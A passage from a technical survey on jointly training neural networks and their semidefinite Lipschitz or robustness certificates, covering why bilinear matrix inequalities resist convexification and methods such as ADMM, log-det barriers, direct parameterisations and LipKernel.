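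The difficulty is that each weight of the small network meets several multipliers. The proof concerns single runs, as in DeepSDP, so it can use all three ReLU conditions. Two of them contain the pre-activation aᵢ:

λᵢzᵢ(aᵢ − zᵢ) and νᵢ(zᵢ − aᵢ).

Since aᵢ contains the weights wᵢ, the matrix contains both λᵢwᵢ and νᵢwᵢ. Substituting yᵢ = λᵢwᵢ turns the second product into (νᵢ/λᵢ)yᵢ, which is still not linear. Constraints that couple neurons of the small network with those of the large one add more products of the same kind. LipSDP avoids this problem because it uses the differences Δz and Δa between two runs. The inequality z ≥ a does not imply Δz ≥ Δa, so each neuron has only one multiplier.

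Drummond and colleagues solved the problem in 2021 by setting νᵢ = λᵢ and giving the cross-network multipliers a similarly fixed pattern. The condition then becomes an LMI, but it can express fewer proofs, and they acknowledge that the bounds become more conservative. In a test on a network with one input and ten hidden neurons, they built smaller networks with one to nine neurons. The proven bound fell with every added neuron, although the actual worst-case error was not monotone and rose at two neurons.

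The two papers and the remark by Pauli and colleagues are therefore compatible, because they concern different objectives. A Lipschitz limit on a network's own weights has one multiplier per weight row and becomes convex in either norm. The same change of variables does not give a convex problem in either norm when the objective is the error between two networks on a bounded region, with the full set of ReLU constraints.

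### Keeping the data and fixing the rest

A reference network can also help if we want to keep the training loss. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026, *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*) train ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a single output by minimising half the sum of squared errors plus a penalty on L², where L is the LipSDP bound.

Here the substitution Y = ΛW would not help, because the predictions would then contain Λ⁻¹Y. Instead, they use a convex restriction, a convex problem whose solutions are all valid for the original one. They take a network that somebody has already trained and fix three things:

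- the multipliers Λ, which makes the LipSDP condition linear in the hidden weights,
- the output weights, including their signs,
- the activation pattern, which records the training examples on which each neuron is active.

For a neuron with weights w and a training example x, the activation pattern becomes a linear constraint, w·x ≥ 0 if the neuron is active and w·x ≤ 0 if not. The neuron's output on that example is then w·x or zero, both linear in w. The squared error and the rest of the problem are convex in the hidden weights.

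The original network satisfies all of these constraints, so the optimum of the convex problem is never worse than the starting point. This guarantee is the main difference from earlier convex programs for training shallow networks, which use activation patterns drawn at random or taken from a trained network. If those programs keep all the patterns of a trained network, they give each pattern one neuron with a positive output weight and one with a negative output weight, which doubles the number of neurons. Any improvement over the original network could then come from either better optimisation or the extra neurons. The new restriction keeps the original number of neurons.

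The output weights must come from a feasible network because the block 2Λ − VᵀV has to be PSD. If Λ is fixed and the output weights are too large, no hidden weights satisfy the constraint. Fixing only the sizes of the output weights would not worsen the optimum, provided none of them is zero in the best network, because we can move a positive factor from one layer to the other across a ReLU. Fixing Λ as well is a limitation when there are several neurons. In the example with one input and one output, the best multipliers were L|vᵢ/wᵢ|, so they change with the hidden weights.

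Yin and Lesage-Landry therefore alternate between running LipSDP on the new network to get better multipliers and solving the convex problem again. Neither step can increase the objective, so its value converges. The limit need not be the global minimum, because the output weights and activation patterns stay fixed.

They tested the method on regression datasets from the UCI repository and on synthetic data, using networks with 100 hidden neurons. They trained each starting network with ordinary gradient descent, adversarial training, or the 2020 method of Pauli, Koch and colleagues with fixed multipliers. After ten independent trials, they compared median squared errors on test data without an attack and under PGD attacks of size 0.1 and 0.2.

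On four datasets, the convex restriction was the only method to reach the lowest median error at all three settings for at least one of the three kinds of starting network. This held for all three kinds on "machine", for two each on "solar" and "wine", and on "servo" only for networks trained with ordinary gradient descent. Yin and Lesage-Landry conclude that the restriction generally finds better solutions than continuing to train the same network with the 2020 method.

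The guarantee covers only the training objective, not the error on new data, and the patterns constrain each neuron only at the training examples. This is consistent with the method succeeding on some datasets but not others, and with its dependence on the starting network, which supplies patterns that the method cannot revise.

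## Why does no known change of variables convexify the general problem?

The substitution Y = ΛW works because the hidden weights appear in the LipSDP matrix only inside that product. It fails if the weights also appear elsewhere, for example in the training loss, next to a second multiplier, in another specification, in the slope limits of the activation functions, or at another position of a convolution.

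### The certified weights do not form a convex set

For the single neuron f(x) = v·ReLU(wx) with L = 1, the certified weights are those with |wv| ≤ 1. This set is not convex, because it contains (2, ½) and (½, 2) but not their midpoint. Affine functions map convex sets to convex sets, so no exact convex reformulation, in any number of unknowns, can express every weight as an affine function of those unknowns. Any such reformulation must recover the weights through a nonlinear formula, such as W = Λ⁻¹Y.

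The training loss then contains the quotient y/λ. For example, the penalty w² is convex in w, but in the new variables it becomes (y/λ)², which is not convex. It equals 0 at (y, λ) = (0, 0.1) and 1 at (1, 1), so a convex function could be at most ½ at the midpoint (0.5, 0.55), but the value there is about 0.83. The squared error on a training example has the same problem, because the prediction also contains y/λ.

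A limit on one neuron's weights stays convex after the substitution. The condition ‖w‖ ≤ t becomes ‖y‖ ≤ tλ, and the tolerance on individual weights in the 1-norm paper stayed linear for the same reason. A limit on a sum over neurons becomes nonconvex because each neuron has its own multiplier. For example, with two neurons and the condition w₁² + w₂² ≤ 1, the weights (1, 0) with multipliers (1, 0.1) satisfy the condition, and so do the weights (0, 1) with multipliers (0.1, 1). At the midpoint in the new variables, both weights are 0.91 and the sum of squares is 1.65, which exceeds the limit.

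Another approach keeps the weights as unknowns and adds a new variable for every product. Kheirandishfard, Zohrizadeh and Madani (2018), in *Convex Relaxation of Bilinear Matrix Inequalities Part I*, collect all unknowns of a BMI in a vector x and write the BMI as an LMI in x and a matrix X, with the extra condition X = xxᵀ. That condition contains all the nonconvexity, and the usual relaxation replaces it with X − xxᵀ ⪰ 0.

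Relaxing is safe in verification because the larger set still contains everything the network can do, but in synthesis that set also contains weights that have no proof. For the single neuron with L = 1, let t stand for λw. The LipSDP matrix is PSD for t = 0, λ = ½ and v = 1. The relaxation allows w = 100 with these values, because the entries of X that stand for λ² and w² can be large enough to keep X − xxᵀ PSD. The Lipschitz constant of that network is 100, not 1. Synthesis therefore needs a convex restriction or a substitution that loses nothing.

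### One row of weights, several multipliers

When a proof covers a region of inputs, as in DeepSDP, both λ and ν multiply a neuron's incoming weights w. Substituting y = λw then leaves the product (ν/λ)y, as in the network-shrinking problem of the previous section.

The simplest workaround is to set ν to zero, which gives up the constraint z ≥ a. The remaining conditions, z(a − z) = 0 and z ≥ 0, let the neuron output zero whatever its input is. For z = max(0, x) on [−1, 1], we then can't prove the true claim x − z ≤ 0. The best provable bound is 1, because x = 1 with z = 0 satisfies the remaining conditions. Some proofs are unaffected, such as the certificate for the two-neuron example, where every ν was already zero. But we can no longer prove a claim that depends on a neuron being active, for example that the output never falls below some floor.

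We can also fix the ratio in advance, ν = ρλ. The terms λz(a − z) and ν(z − a) then combine into λ(z − ρ)(a − z), which is nonnegative exactly when z lies between ρ and a. The ReLU has been replaced by this much looser condition. The table gives the best bounds it allows for z = max(0, x) on [−1, 1]:

| Ratio ρ | Bound on z (true maximum 1) | Bound on x − z (true maximum 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
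| ½ | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2.125 | 0.125 |

From ρ = ½ upwards the bounds are ρ + 1/(4ρ) and 1/(4ρ). The second follows from the identity

x − z + (1/ρ)(z − ρ)(x − z) + (1 − x²)/(4ρ) = 1/(4ρ) − (1/ρ)(z − x/2)²,

and the first from a similar one.

For a single specification, most of this loss disappears because the weights are also unknown. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by s > 0 and divide its outgoing weights by s, the multipliers that give the same proof become λ/s² and ν/s, so the ratio ν/λ grows by a factor of s. We can therefore rescale any proof in which both multipliers of every neuron are positive until ν = λ. Then λw and λb are the only products left, and the condition is an LMI. If a proof needs one of the multipliers to be exactly zero, we may only be able to approach it, as the last column of the table illustrates.

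Setting ν = λ, as Drummond and colleagues did in 2021, therefore loses little by itself. The difficulty comes from the conditions on pairs of neurons, such as zᵢ(zⱼ − aⱼ) ≥ 0, because each pair has its own multiplier, which multiplies the same weights wⱼ. A neuron of the small network then has dozens of ratios, and rescaling the neuron adjusts only one of them.

### Several specifications for one network

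Each specification has its own proof, but all the proofs are about the same weights. With two specifications, the substitution gives Y₁ = Λ₁W and Y₂ = Λ₂W, and these describe one network only if

Λ₂Y₁ = Λ₁Y₂,

which is bilinear. A classifier with ten classes has nine specifications for each input region, and there may be a region around every training image.

If all specifications use the same multipliers, the problem becomes convex again, but the bounds can be looser, as the table shows. Suppose we want upper bounds on both z and x − z. Separate proofs give the true values, 1 and 0. With a shared ratio, the two bounds exceed the true values by a total of at least √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41, with the minimum at a ratio of about 0.71. Rescaling the neuron doesn't help, because it changes the ratio for both proofs at once.

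The same obstacle arose earlier in control theory. For a single linear plant whose full state is available to the controller, the substitution K = ÑQ from the previous section makes the design problem convex. If one controller has to stabilise several plants, each plant has its own Lyapunov function and so its own Q, and the product ÑQ differs from plant to plant. In *NP-hardness of some linear control design problems*, Blondel and Tsitsiklis (1994) list this problem as unsolved when the controller has access to the full state, and prove it NP-hard when the controller has access only to a measurement.

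Some pairs of specifications have no joint proof. In *Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds*, Soletskyi and Dalrymple (2024) train a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres of radii 1 and 1.3. They require a proof that the score is at most zero on the whole inner ball. The weights and the dual multipliers are both unknown, and the authors call the resulting problem non-convex. They don't also require a proof that the score is at least zero on the outer sphere, because that would force the score to be zero everywhere in the inner ball.

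The outer sphere enters the program only through the constraint that the average squared length of the input, read from the lifted matrix P, equals 1.69. If we take the P for a run of the network from a point at distance 1 and add 0.69 to one of the diagonal entries that stand for squared inputs, the matrix stays PSD. No ReLU condition contains a squared input, so the relaxation for the outer sphere also contains this run. The same argument works for any point inside the ball, whatever the weights and multipliers.

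### Slope limits that move with the weights

Proofs are tighter when they use the slopes that an activation function takes on the region, but those slopes depend on the weights. For tanh(wx) with x in [−1, 1], the smallest slope of tanh is 1 − tanh²(w), which is 0.79 for w = ½, 0.42 for w = 1 and 0.07 for w = 2. A proof that uses the local slope therefore contains a nonlinear function of w, multiplied by λ and by w.

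With ReLU, the dependence is discontinuous. A neuron is active on the whole region, inactive on the whole region, or undecided, meaning active on only part of it. For inputs in [−1, 1], the neuron max(0, wx + b) is always active for (w, b) = (1, 1) and always inactive for (1, −1), but undecided at the midpoint (1, 0). The weights that make the neuron always active or always inactive form two separate convex pieces, and N neurons have up to 3ᴺ combinations of cases.

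We can avoid this by choosing the range of each pre-activation before the weights. Suppose the inputs form a box of half-width ε around x̂ and we want the pre-activation to stay within [−r, r]. This requires |w·x̂ + b| + ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) ≤ r. Multiplying by λ gives

|y·x̂ + λb| + ε(|y₁| + |y₂| + …) ≤ rλ,

which is convex in y, λb and λ. Later layers work the same way, because the chosen ranges also limit their inputs. The result is a convex restriction. If r is too small, it excludes good networks, and if r is too large, the slope limits are hardly better than the global ones. For functions like tanh there is a second difficulty, because a positive smallest slope also violates the sign condition and calls for the loop transformation.

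### Shared weights in convolutions

A convolutional layer applies the same filter, a small set of weights, at every position of its input, so the rows of W are shifted copies of each other. If every neuron has its own multiplier, the rows of Y = ΛW are scaled differently. Requiring them to come from one filter then gives the bilinear equation λⱼyᵢ = λᵢyⱼ, after undoing the shift. The equation becomes linear if all positions of a filter share one multiplier.

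Sharing one multiplier across positions can loosen the Lipschitz bound. In one example, a network with two inputs has a hidden layer that applies the filter (1, 1) at both positions and wraps round at the edge, so both neurons compute φ(x₁ + x₂). The output uses only the first neuron. The Lipschitz constant is √2 ≈ 1.41, which LipSDP finds by giving the second neuron a multiplier of zero. With one multiplier for both neurons, the best bound is 1 + 1/√2 ≈ 1.71. The bound should loosen less in networks whose later layers treat all positions alike.

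### What the hardness of BMIs settles

Toker and Özbay proved in 1995 that solving BMIs is NP-hard in general. A short argument shows why, starting from number partitioning, the problem of splitting a list of integers into two groups with equal sums. The list 3, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 can be split this way, since 3 + 2 = 1 + 1 + 2 + 1. For integers a₁, …, aₙ, introduce unknowns xᵢ and yᵢ and require

xᵢ = yᵢ, −1 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1, xᵢyᵢ ≥ 1, and a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ = 0.

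The first three conditions force xᵢ² ≥ 1 and |xᵢ| ≤ 1, so every xᵢ is 1 or −1. The last condition then requires the integers with xᵢ = 1 to have the same sum as those with xᵢ = −1. Each inequality can be one diagonal entry of a matrix, and each equation can be two, so all the conditions fit into one BMI with 5n + 2 rows. A fast method for all BMIs would therefore solve number partitioning, and every other problem in NP, quickly. The condition xy ≥ 1 was convex for positive unknowns, but here the unknowns can have either sign, so the set has two pieces, and the difficulty is in choosing between them for every i.

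This result covers BMIs as a class, but particular families of BMIs can still be easy. For example, the LipSDP condition with free weights is a BMI, and one substitution makes it linear. Blondel and Tsitsiklis's paper contains several pairs of similar problems that differ in difficulty. Suppose some entries of a matrix are fixed and the others may vary between −1 and 1. Deciding whether some choice of the free entries makes the matrix stable is NP-hard. If the matrix must also be symmetric, the question becomes a semidefinite program. Designing a linear controller that uses the full state is a convex problem, but it becomes NP-hard if each entry of the gain matrix must lie in a given interval.

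Interval limits on a network's weights remain convex under Y = ΛW because Λ is diagonal and scales each row of weights by a single number. The matrix Q in the controller problem mixes the entries of a row, so interval limits on the controller's entries do not generally stay convex. Blondel and Tsitsiklis could not settle the complexity of the most basic case, in which the controller uses only a measurement and its entries have no limits, but they conjectured that it is also NP-hard.

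The training objective can matter just as much. Bartan and Pilanci (2021), in *Neural Spectrahedra and Semidefinite Lifts*, study networks with one hidden layer and the activation function u². They prove that finding the best network is NP-hard for any number of neurons when the training penalty is the sum of squared weights (standard weight decay). If the penalty is the sum of cubes, a semidefinite program finds the best network in polynomial time, provided the network has at least as many neurons as inputs.

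A single neuron α(u·x)² shows why. Its size is t = |α|·‖u‖², and we can shift a factor between α and u without changing the function. With the split that minimises each penalty, the squared penalty is proportional to t^(2/3) and the cubic penalty to t. Because t^(2/3) is concave, the squared penalty favours a few large neurons, and choosing them is a combinatorial problem. The cubic penalty is linear in t, so it stays convex when we sum over neurons.

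With the activation u² + u, lifting replaces uuᵀ by a matrix U ⪰ uuᵀ, and the predictions contain the product αU. Replacing that product with a new variable Û does not convexify the problem in general, because multiplying U ⪰ uuᵀ by a negative α reverses the inequality. The substitution would work if we knew the sign of every α. For example, if α > 0 and û = αu, the condition becomes the LMI [Û û; ûᵀ α] ⪰ 0.

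For networks trained on data, the hardness of ordinary training is a more direct argument than the general hardness of BMIs. If every reasonable network satisfies the specification, joint training is just ordinary training. Finding the single ReLU neuron that best fits a dataset is already NP-hard, so no efficiently solvable convex program covers all such problems unless P = NP. This argument doesn't apply to problems without a dataset, such as finding the small network with the best provable approximation to a large one.

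### Convex forms over a harder cone

NP-hardness doesn't rule out a convex formulation, because optimising over a convex set can itself be NP-hard. The constraint |wv| ≤ 1 is nonconvex in the weights, but the average of two certified functions can also be certified, though it may need twice as many neurons. To average two certified networks with one hidden layer, V₁φ(W₁x) and V₂φ(W₂x), we put their neurons side by side in one network and halve all output weights and multipliers. Since ‖½p + ½q‖² ≤ ½‖p‖² + ½‖q‖², the LipSDP expression of the combined network is at least the average of the original two, and so is nonnegative. The extra neurons can be necessary, since one neuron without bias can compute ReLU(x) or ReLU(−x) but not their average, |x|/2.

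Prakhya, Birdal and Yurtsever (2024), in *Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, turn this kind of convexity into a finite program for ordinary training. Let the rows of X be the n training inputs, with d features each, and let a neuron have incoming weights u and outgoing weights v. Its outputs on the data are the positive part of Xu. Call this vector p and call the negative part q, so that

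Xu = p − q, p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0 and pᵀq = 0.

Stacking p, q, u and v into one vector for each neuron and summing the outer products of these vectors over all neurons gives a matrix. The network's predictions are the sum of pvᵀ, which is a block of this matrix, and weight decay is the sum of some of its diagonal entries. Both are linear in the matrix, so any convex loss on the predictions is also convex in the matrix. The remaining constraints are two linear conditions combined into one equation, a PSD condition, and the condition that the block for p and q is completely positive. The matrix has c + d + 2n rows for c outputs, regardless of the number of neurons.

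The program has the same optimal value as training if the network is wide enough, and max(c + d + 2n, 2n² + n − 1) neurons are always enough. For n = 1,000 training examples, that is about two million neurons. The program is still hard to solve because of its completely positive condition, as is the exact form of verification.

Their program has no certificate, but a LipSDP limit fits into it. For a ReLU network, rescaling the neurons can make every multiplier equal to 1 without changing the function. Taking the Schur complement of the middle block of the LipSDP matrix then leaves

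[L²I − ½WᵀW −½(VW)ᵀ; −½VW I − ½VVᵀ] ⪰ 0.

The matrices WᵀW, VW and VVᵀ are the sums of uuᵀ, vuᵀ and vvᵀ over all neurons. These sums are blocks of the matrix in the program, so the condition is an LMI in the lifted variable. For one neuron it reduces to w² ≤ L²(2 − v²), the same condition as before with λ = 1. Without weight decay, which rescaling would change, training a wide enough ReLU network with one hidden layer under a LipSDP limit can be written exactly as a convex problem, and all the difficulty is in the cone constraint.

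Prakhya and colleagues compute with the doubly nonnegative relaxation, which is also used in verification. Its optimum is a lower bound on the training loss of a network of any width. On a spiral-shaped dataset of 60 points, the bound was 98% of the loss that gradient descent reached with 300 neurons when weight decay was strong, and 77% when it was weak. The true gap may be smaller, because gradient descent may not have found the best network. The relaxation's solution is generally not a network, so they round it to one with a heuristic that has no guarantee. If the program included a Lipschitz limit, we would have to check that the rounded network still satisfied it.

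The computation is also slow. With 1,000 MNIST images reduced to 20 features each, the program took 18 hours under strong weight decay and 43 hours under weak decay. The rounded networks classified 79% and 78% of the test images correctly, compared with 82% and 80% for gradient descent.

An older exact program avoids the difficult cone by listing every activation pattern that the training data allow. Bartan and Pilanci bound the number of patterns by 2r(e(n − 1)/r)ʳ, where n is the number of training examples and r is the rank of the data matrix. For fixed r the bound is polynomial in n, but for n = 1,000 and r = 20 it is about 10⁴⁴.

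Training a network without activation functions has an exact convex reformulation for every width and depth, as Prakhya and Yurtsever (2026) show in *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting*. Such a network multiplies the input by several weight matrices in a row, which amounts to multiplying it by a single matrix whose rank is at most the width r of the narrowest layer. Training therefore means finding the best matrix of rank at most r. A PSD matrix M has rank at most r exactly when there is a matrix S with trace r and 0 ⪯ S ⪯ I such that ⟨M, I − S⟩ = 0. Lifting all products of the unknowns in this formulation gives a linear program over a generalised completely positive cone.

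The size of Prakhya and Yurtsever's program depends only on the numbers of inputs and outputs, but for 784 inputs and 10 outputs the lifted matrix has about 1.9 million rows. Classical reduced-rank regression already solves the same training problem with a singular value decomposition, and Prakhya and Yurtsever call the value of their program "primarily structural".

Even an exact solution of the convex program may not give a network, because the program can return an average of the matrices of several optimal networks. Suppose the target is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, the data are the two unit vectors, and r = 1. The matrices [1 0; 0 0] and [0 0; 0 1] are both optimal, but their average is half the identity, which has rank two and so exceeds r.

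### Who calls convexification open

Drummond and colleagues' 2021 paper lists "exploring the convexification of the bi-linear matrix inequality of the synthesis problem" as an open problem. Their synthesis problem is to approximate a large network by a small one. For BMIs in control theory, Kheirandishfard and colleagues wrote in 2018 that designing an efficient algorithm "has remained an open problem". Neither paper rules out a suitable change of variables for the network problem.

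Control engineers still work around the general case. *Communication-Aware Dissipative Output Feedback Control* (2026) replaces a BMI with an LMI that contains a matrix G chosen in advance. For single numbers, the condition q + 2xy < 0 becomes

q + (x + gy)²/(2g) < 0, with a fixed g > 0.

The Schur complement turns this into an LMI in q, x and y. The new left side exceeds the old one by (x − gy)²/(2g), so every solution of the LMI also satisfies the original inequality, and the two left sides are equal when x = gy. As with ν and λ, the ratio of two unknowns has to be guessed before solving for them, and here g is the guess for x/y.

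## How are weights and certificates trained together without a convex form?

Without a convex form, joint training can only search locally, but any certificate it finds is still a valid proof. The methods differ in which network the proof covers when training stops, how large a network they can handle, and which networks they exclude.

### Two copies of the weights

In 2020, Pauli and colleagues fixed the multipliers Λ, which makes the LipSDP condition an LMI in the weights, and separated that LMI from the loss. They used ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, which solves a problem with two difficult parts by giving each part its own copy of the unknowns. Here the loss receives the weights W, the LMI receives a copy W̄, and the method pushes the two copies together. A matrix R holds a price for each entry in which they disagree. Each round has three steps:

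1. Train W by gradient descent on loss(W) + ⟨R, W − W̄⟩ + (ρ/2)‖W − W̄‖².
2. Solve an SDP for the W̄ that minimises −⟨R, W̄⟩ + (ρ/2)‖W − W̄‖² subject to the LMI.
3. Add ρ(W − W̄) to R.

The parameter ρ sets how heavily the method penalises differences between the copies. One version fixes the Lipschitz bound L in advance, while the other adds a penalty μL² to the second step and makes L a variable in the SDP.

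For example, consider a single weight w with loss (w − 2)², constraint |w| ≤ 1 and ρ = 2. Starting from w̄ = 0 and a Lagrange multiplier of zero, w takes the values 1, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, while w̄ stays at 1 from the first round. Both copies converge to 1, which minimises the loss under the constraint.

If training stops early, the proof covers W̄ but not W. The SDP enforces the LMI on W̄ in every round, so the network with weights W̄ always respects the prescribed bound. The network with weights W has the low loss but no certificate until the two copies agree. Pauli and colleagues do not prove that the copies will ever agree, because the loss is not convex.

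The tests used two tanh networks, one with two hidden layers of ten neurons on a two-dimensional problem and one with a single hidden layer of 50 neurons on shrunken MNIST images. The ADMM runs started from the networks trained with weight decay.

| Problem | Training | Test accuracy | Proven L | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional | ordinary | 88.7% | 242 | 13 s |
| Two-dimensional | weight decay | 86.1% | 69.5 | 17 s |
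| Two-dimensional | ADMM | 90.6% | 67.2 | 531 s |
| MNIST | ordinary | 96.7% | 96.6 | 56 s |
| MNIST | weight decay | 90.6% | 9.5 | 57 s |
| MNIST | ADMM | 96.5% | 8.7 | 2,566 s |

On MNIST, ADMM cut the proven bound by a factor of 11 with almost no loss of accuracy, but training took 45 times as long.

Yin and colleagues also used ADMM to train their stabilising controllers, with the nonconvex equation f(N)Q = K replacing W = W̄. If ADMM stops early, it may not produce a certified controller, because a pair (Q, K) need not correspond to any ordinary network.

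### A barrier that keeps the matrix positive

In 2022, Pauli and colleagues dropped the second copy. They added a term to the loss that grows without limit as the certificate approaches failure:

loss − ρ·log det M(W, Λ),

where M is the LipSDP matrix. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so it falls to zero, and its negative logarithm rises to infinity, when the smallest eigenvalue reaches zero. Training starts with weights small enough to satisfy M ≻ 0 and then takes ordinary gradient steps on the weights and, if desired, on the multipliers too. This is possible because the method never solves an SDP, so it doesn't need the condition to be linear.

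The gradient of log det M is M⁻¹. To compute it, the method factors M into CCᵀ with C lower triangular, a Cholesky decomposition. The factorisation succeeds only if M is positive definite, so the same calculation checks the certificate. Since M is block-tridiagonal, this takes one small factorisation per layer. If a step leaves the feasible set, a smaller step is necessary. Pauli and colleagues avoid leaving the set in practice by using small, shrinking steps. Apart from rounding error, every network that passes the check has a certificate, so training can stop at any time.

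For the single neuron f(x) = v·ReLU(wx), the determinant is L²(2λ − v²) − λ²w². It is largest at λ = L²/w², where it equals L²(L² − w²v²)/w². With this multiplier, the barrier becomes infinite exactly when |wv|, the neuron's true Lipschitz constant, reaches L.

The formula also shows that the combined objective has no minimum for ReLU networks. Moving a factor s from a neuron's outgoing weights to its incoming weights leaves the function unchanged but multiplies the largest determinant by 1/s², so the barrier can keep falling as w shrinks and v grows. This drift is slow because the barrier is logarithmic, and either ordinary weight decay on v or fixing the multipliers stops it.

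The next table shows the two-dimensional problem again, with the Lipschitz constant limited to 50 and results averaged over 20 networks. Projection means solving an SDP after every gradient step to return to the feasible set. Times are multiples of the ordinary training time.

| Training | Proven L | Test accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 10,780 | 86.8% | 1 |
| projection | 48.3 | 90.2% | 7.4 |
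| ADMM | 46.1 | 85.1% | 78.7 |
| barrier, free multipliers | 43.9 | 90.3% | 1.15 |
| barrier, fixed multipliers | 48.0 | 90.4% | 1.30 |

Freeing the multipliers did not change accuracy here. This is weak evidence that fixing them is harmless, because the problem is small and the limit of 50 is generous.

On MNIST, the barrier method with free multipliers reached 98.2% accuracy with a proven bound of 16.7, and took 1.74 times as long as ordinary training. Rerunning the 2020 code gave 88.3% accuracy with a bound of 7.8, and took 104 times as long as ordinary training. The two accuracies are not comparable because the bounds differ. The 2020 paper reported 96.5% accuracy with a bound of 8.7.

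The largest test was the discriminator of a Wasserstein GAN, which needs a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Of the usual remedies, clipping the weights gave a proven bound of 0.005, which leaves the network almost flat, and penalising the gradient gave one above 1,000. With the barrier, the measured bound was about 1.4. It exceeds 1 only because a full LipSDP run on the network was intractable, so Pauli and colleagues had to measure the bound with a coarser method than the one that enforced the constraint. Training with the barrier took about 2.4 times as long as with clipping.

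### Weights that cannot violate the condition

A direct parameterisation computes the weights from free parameters, using a formula whose output always satisfies the matrix inequality. Ordinary gradient descent can then update the free parameters with no constraint to check.

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, do this for equilibrium networks, another name for the implicit networks that Junnarkar and colleagues use as controllers:

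z = φ(Wz + Ux + b), f(x) = Vz.

A layered network is the special case in which W passes signals only from each layer to the next.

The derivation starts like LipSDP's, from the difference Δ between two runs. Here Δa = WΔz + UΔx, and the slope restriction gives ΔzᵀΛ(Δa − Δz) ≥ 0. Let A = Λ(I − W), and suppose that

A + Aᵀ ≻ (1/L)(VᵀV + ΛUUᵀΛ).

Then

L‖Δx‖² − ‖VΔz‖²/L − 2ΔzᵀΛ(Δa − Δz)
= L‖Δx‖² − ‖VΔz‖²/L − 2ΔzᵀΛUΔx + Δzᵀ(A + Aᵀ)Δz
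≥ L‖Δx‖² − 2ΔzᵀΛUΔx + ‖UᵀΛΔz‖²/L
= ‖√L·Δx − UᵀΛΔz/√L‖² ≥ 0.

The slope term subtracted on the left is nonnegative, so removing it cannot lower the left side. This leaves L‖Δx‖² − ‖VΔz‖²/L ≥ 0, so the network's output changes by at most L‖Δx‖.

It remains to find every A that satisfies the condition. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and a skew-symmetric part, which changes sign when transposed. The skew part cancels in A + Aᵀ, so the condition leaves it free. The symmetric part must exceed half of the right side by a positive definite matrix, and any matrix of the form GᵀG + εI with ε > 0 is positive definite. So choose U, V, G and N freely, choose any positive diagonal Λ, and set

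A = (1/2L)(VᵀV + ΛUUᵀΛ) + GᵀG + εI + N − Nᵀ, W = I − Λ⁻¹A.

The condition holds for every choice. Conversely, the formula can produce every W that satisfies the condition, if ε is small enough.

Suppose a single neuron has U = V = 2, L = Λ = 1 and G = 0. Ignoring the tiny ε, the formula gives A = 4 and W = −3. When the neuron is active, z = −3z + 2x, so z = x/2 and f(x) = x. The feedback reduces the slope from 4 to 1.

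The condition is an LMI in Λ, ΛW, ΛU and V, so the formula describes the same kind of convex set as the substitution Y = ΛW. The formula replaces the solver, but the loss remains nonconvex in the free parameters. The condition also guarantees that the equation for z has exactly one solution for every input.

Revay and colleagues trained such networks on MNIST and searched for the steepest slope with an attack:

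| Prescribed L | Test error | Steepest slope found |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.08% | 239 |
| 5 | 1.81% | 2.91 |
| 1 | 2.36% | 0.87 |
| 0.4 | 4.44% | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 7.41% | 0.18 |

For limits of 1 and below, the steepest slope observed was at least 86% of the limit, so the certified limit was nearly tight. An epoch took about 15 seconds, slightly less than for the unconstrained equilibrium network. Under gradient-sign attacks of Euclidean size up to 5, the network with a limit of 1 misclassified 19% of the images and the unconstrained one 49%. This is a simple attack, and a stronger one could raise both error rates. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, a convolutional version with a limit of 2 had a steepest observed slope of only 0.8. Revay and colleagues suspect that the more restrictive multipliers they used there caused this larger gap.

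### One condition per layer

An equilibrium network has to solve an equation for every input. For ordinary layered networks, the LipSDP matrix can instead be split into one condition per layer. Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LipKernel*, attach a positive definite matrix X to every boundary between layers and require

[X₋ −WᵀΛ; −ΛW 2Λ − X] ⪰ 0,

where X₋ belongs to the layer's input and X to its output. The condition guarantees ΔzᵀXΔz ≤ ΔuᵀX₋Δu, where u is the input to the layer and z its output. Start with X₋ = L²I at the network's input and require the last layer to satisfy X₋ − WᵀW ⪰ 0. Chaining the inequalities then proves the Lipschitz bound L.

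To satisfy the condition by construction, the method uses the Cayley transform. It takes any square matrix Y and any matrix Z with equally many columns, and returns two matrices P and Q with PᵀP + QᵀQ = I. With X₋ = HᵀH and a free diagonal matrix Γ, set

W = √2·Γ⁻¹QᵀH, Λ = Γ², X = 2ΓPᵀPΓ.

The Schur complement of the layer condition is then 2Γ² − 2ΓPᵀPΓ − 2ΓQᵀQΓ, which is exactly zero.

For a network with one hidden neuron, P and Q are numbers p and q with p² + q² = 1, and the incoming weight is √2·qL/Γ. The outgoing weight has magnitude at most √2·|p|Γ, so the product of the weights has magnitude at most 2|pq|L, which never exceeds L. Γ cancels because it only moves scale between the layers.

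The matrix X lets a layer stretch its input by a factor of more than 1 if the next layer compensates. For example, both weight matrices in the earlier two-neuron tanh network that approximates a cosine have spectral norm √2, yet the network satisfies the layer conditions with L = 1. A method that limits each layer's norm to 1 has to flatten the curve, so it fits the cosine visibly worse.

For convolutions, LipKernel treats the filter as a system with a memory of earlier pixels. Its formula returns the filter entries, so the trained layer is an ordinary convolution. Two earlier parameterisations compute their convolutions through Fourier transforms instead. On randomly generated layers, LipKernel took from under 1 millisecond to about 100 milliseconds, while the Fourier versions were roughly 100 to 1,000 times slower. LipKernel also allows pooling, strides and zero padding.

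For fully connected layers, the formula can produce every weight matrix that satisfies the layer condition. For two-dimensional convolutions, Pauli and colleagues prove only that the layers the formula produces satisfy the condition. The general matrix equation for the memory has no known solution formula in two dimensions, so they construct a solution that uses the special structure of a finite filter.

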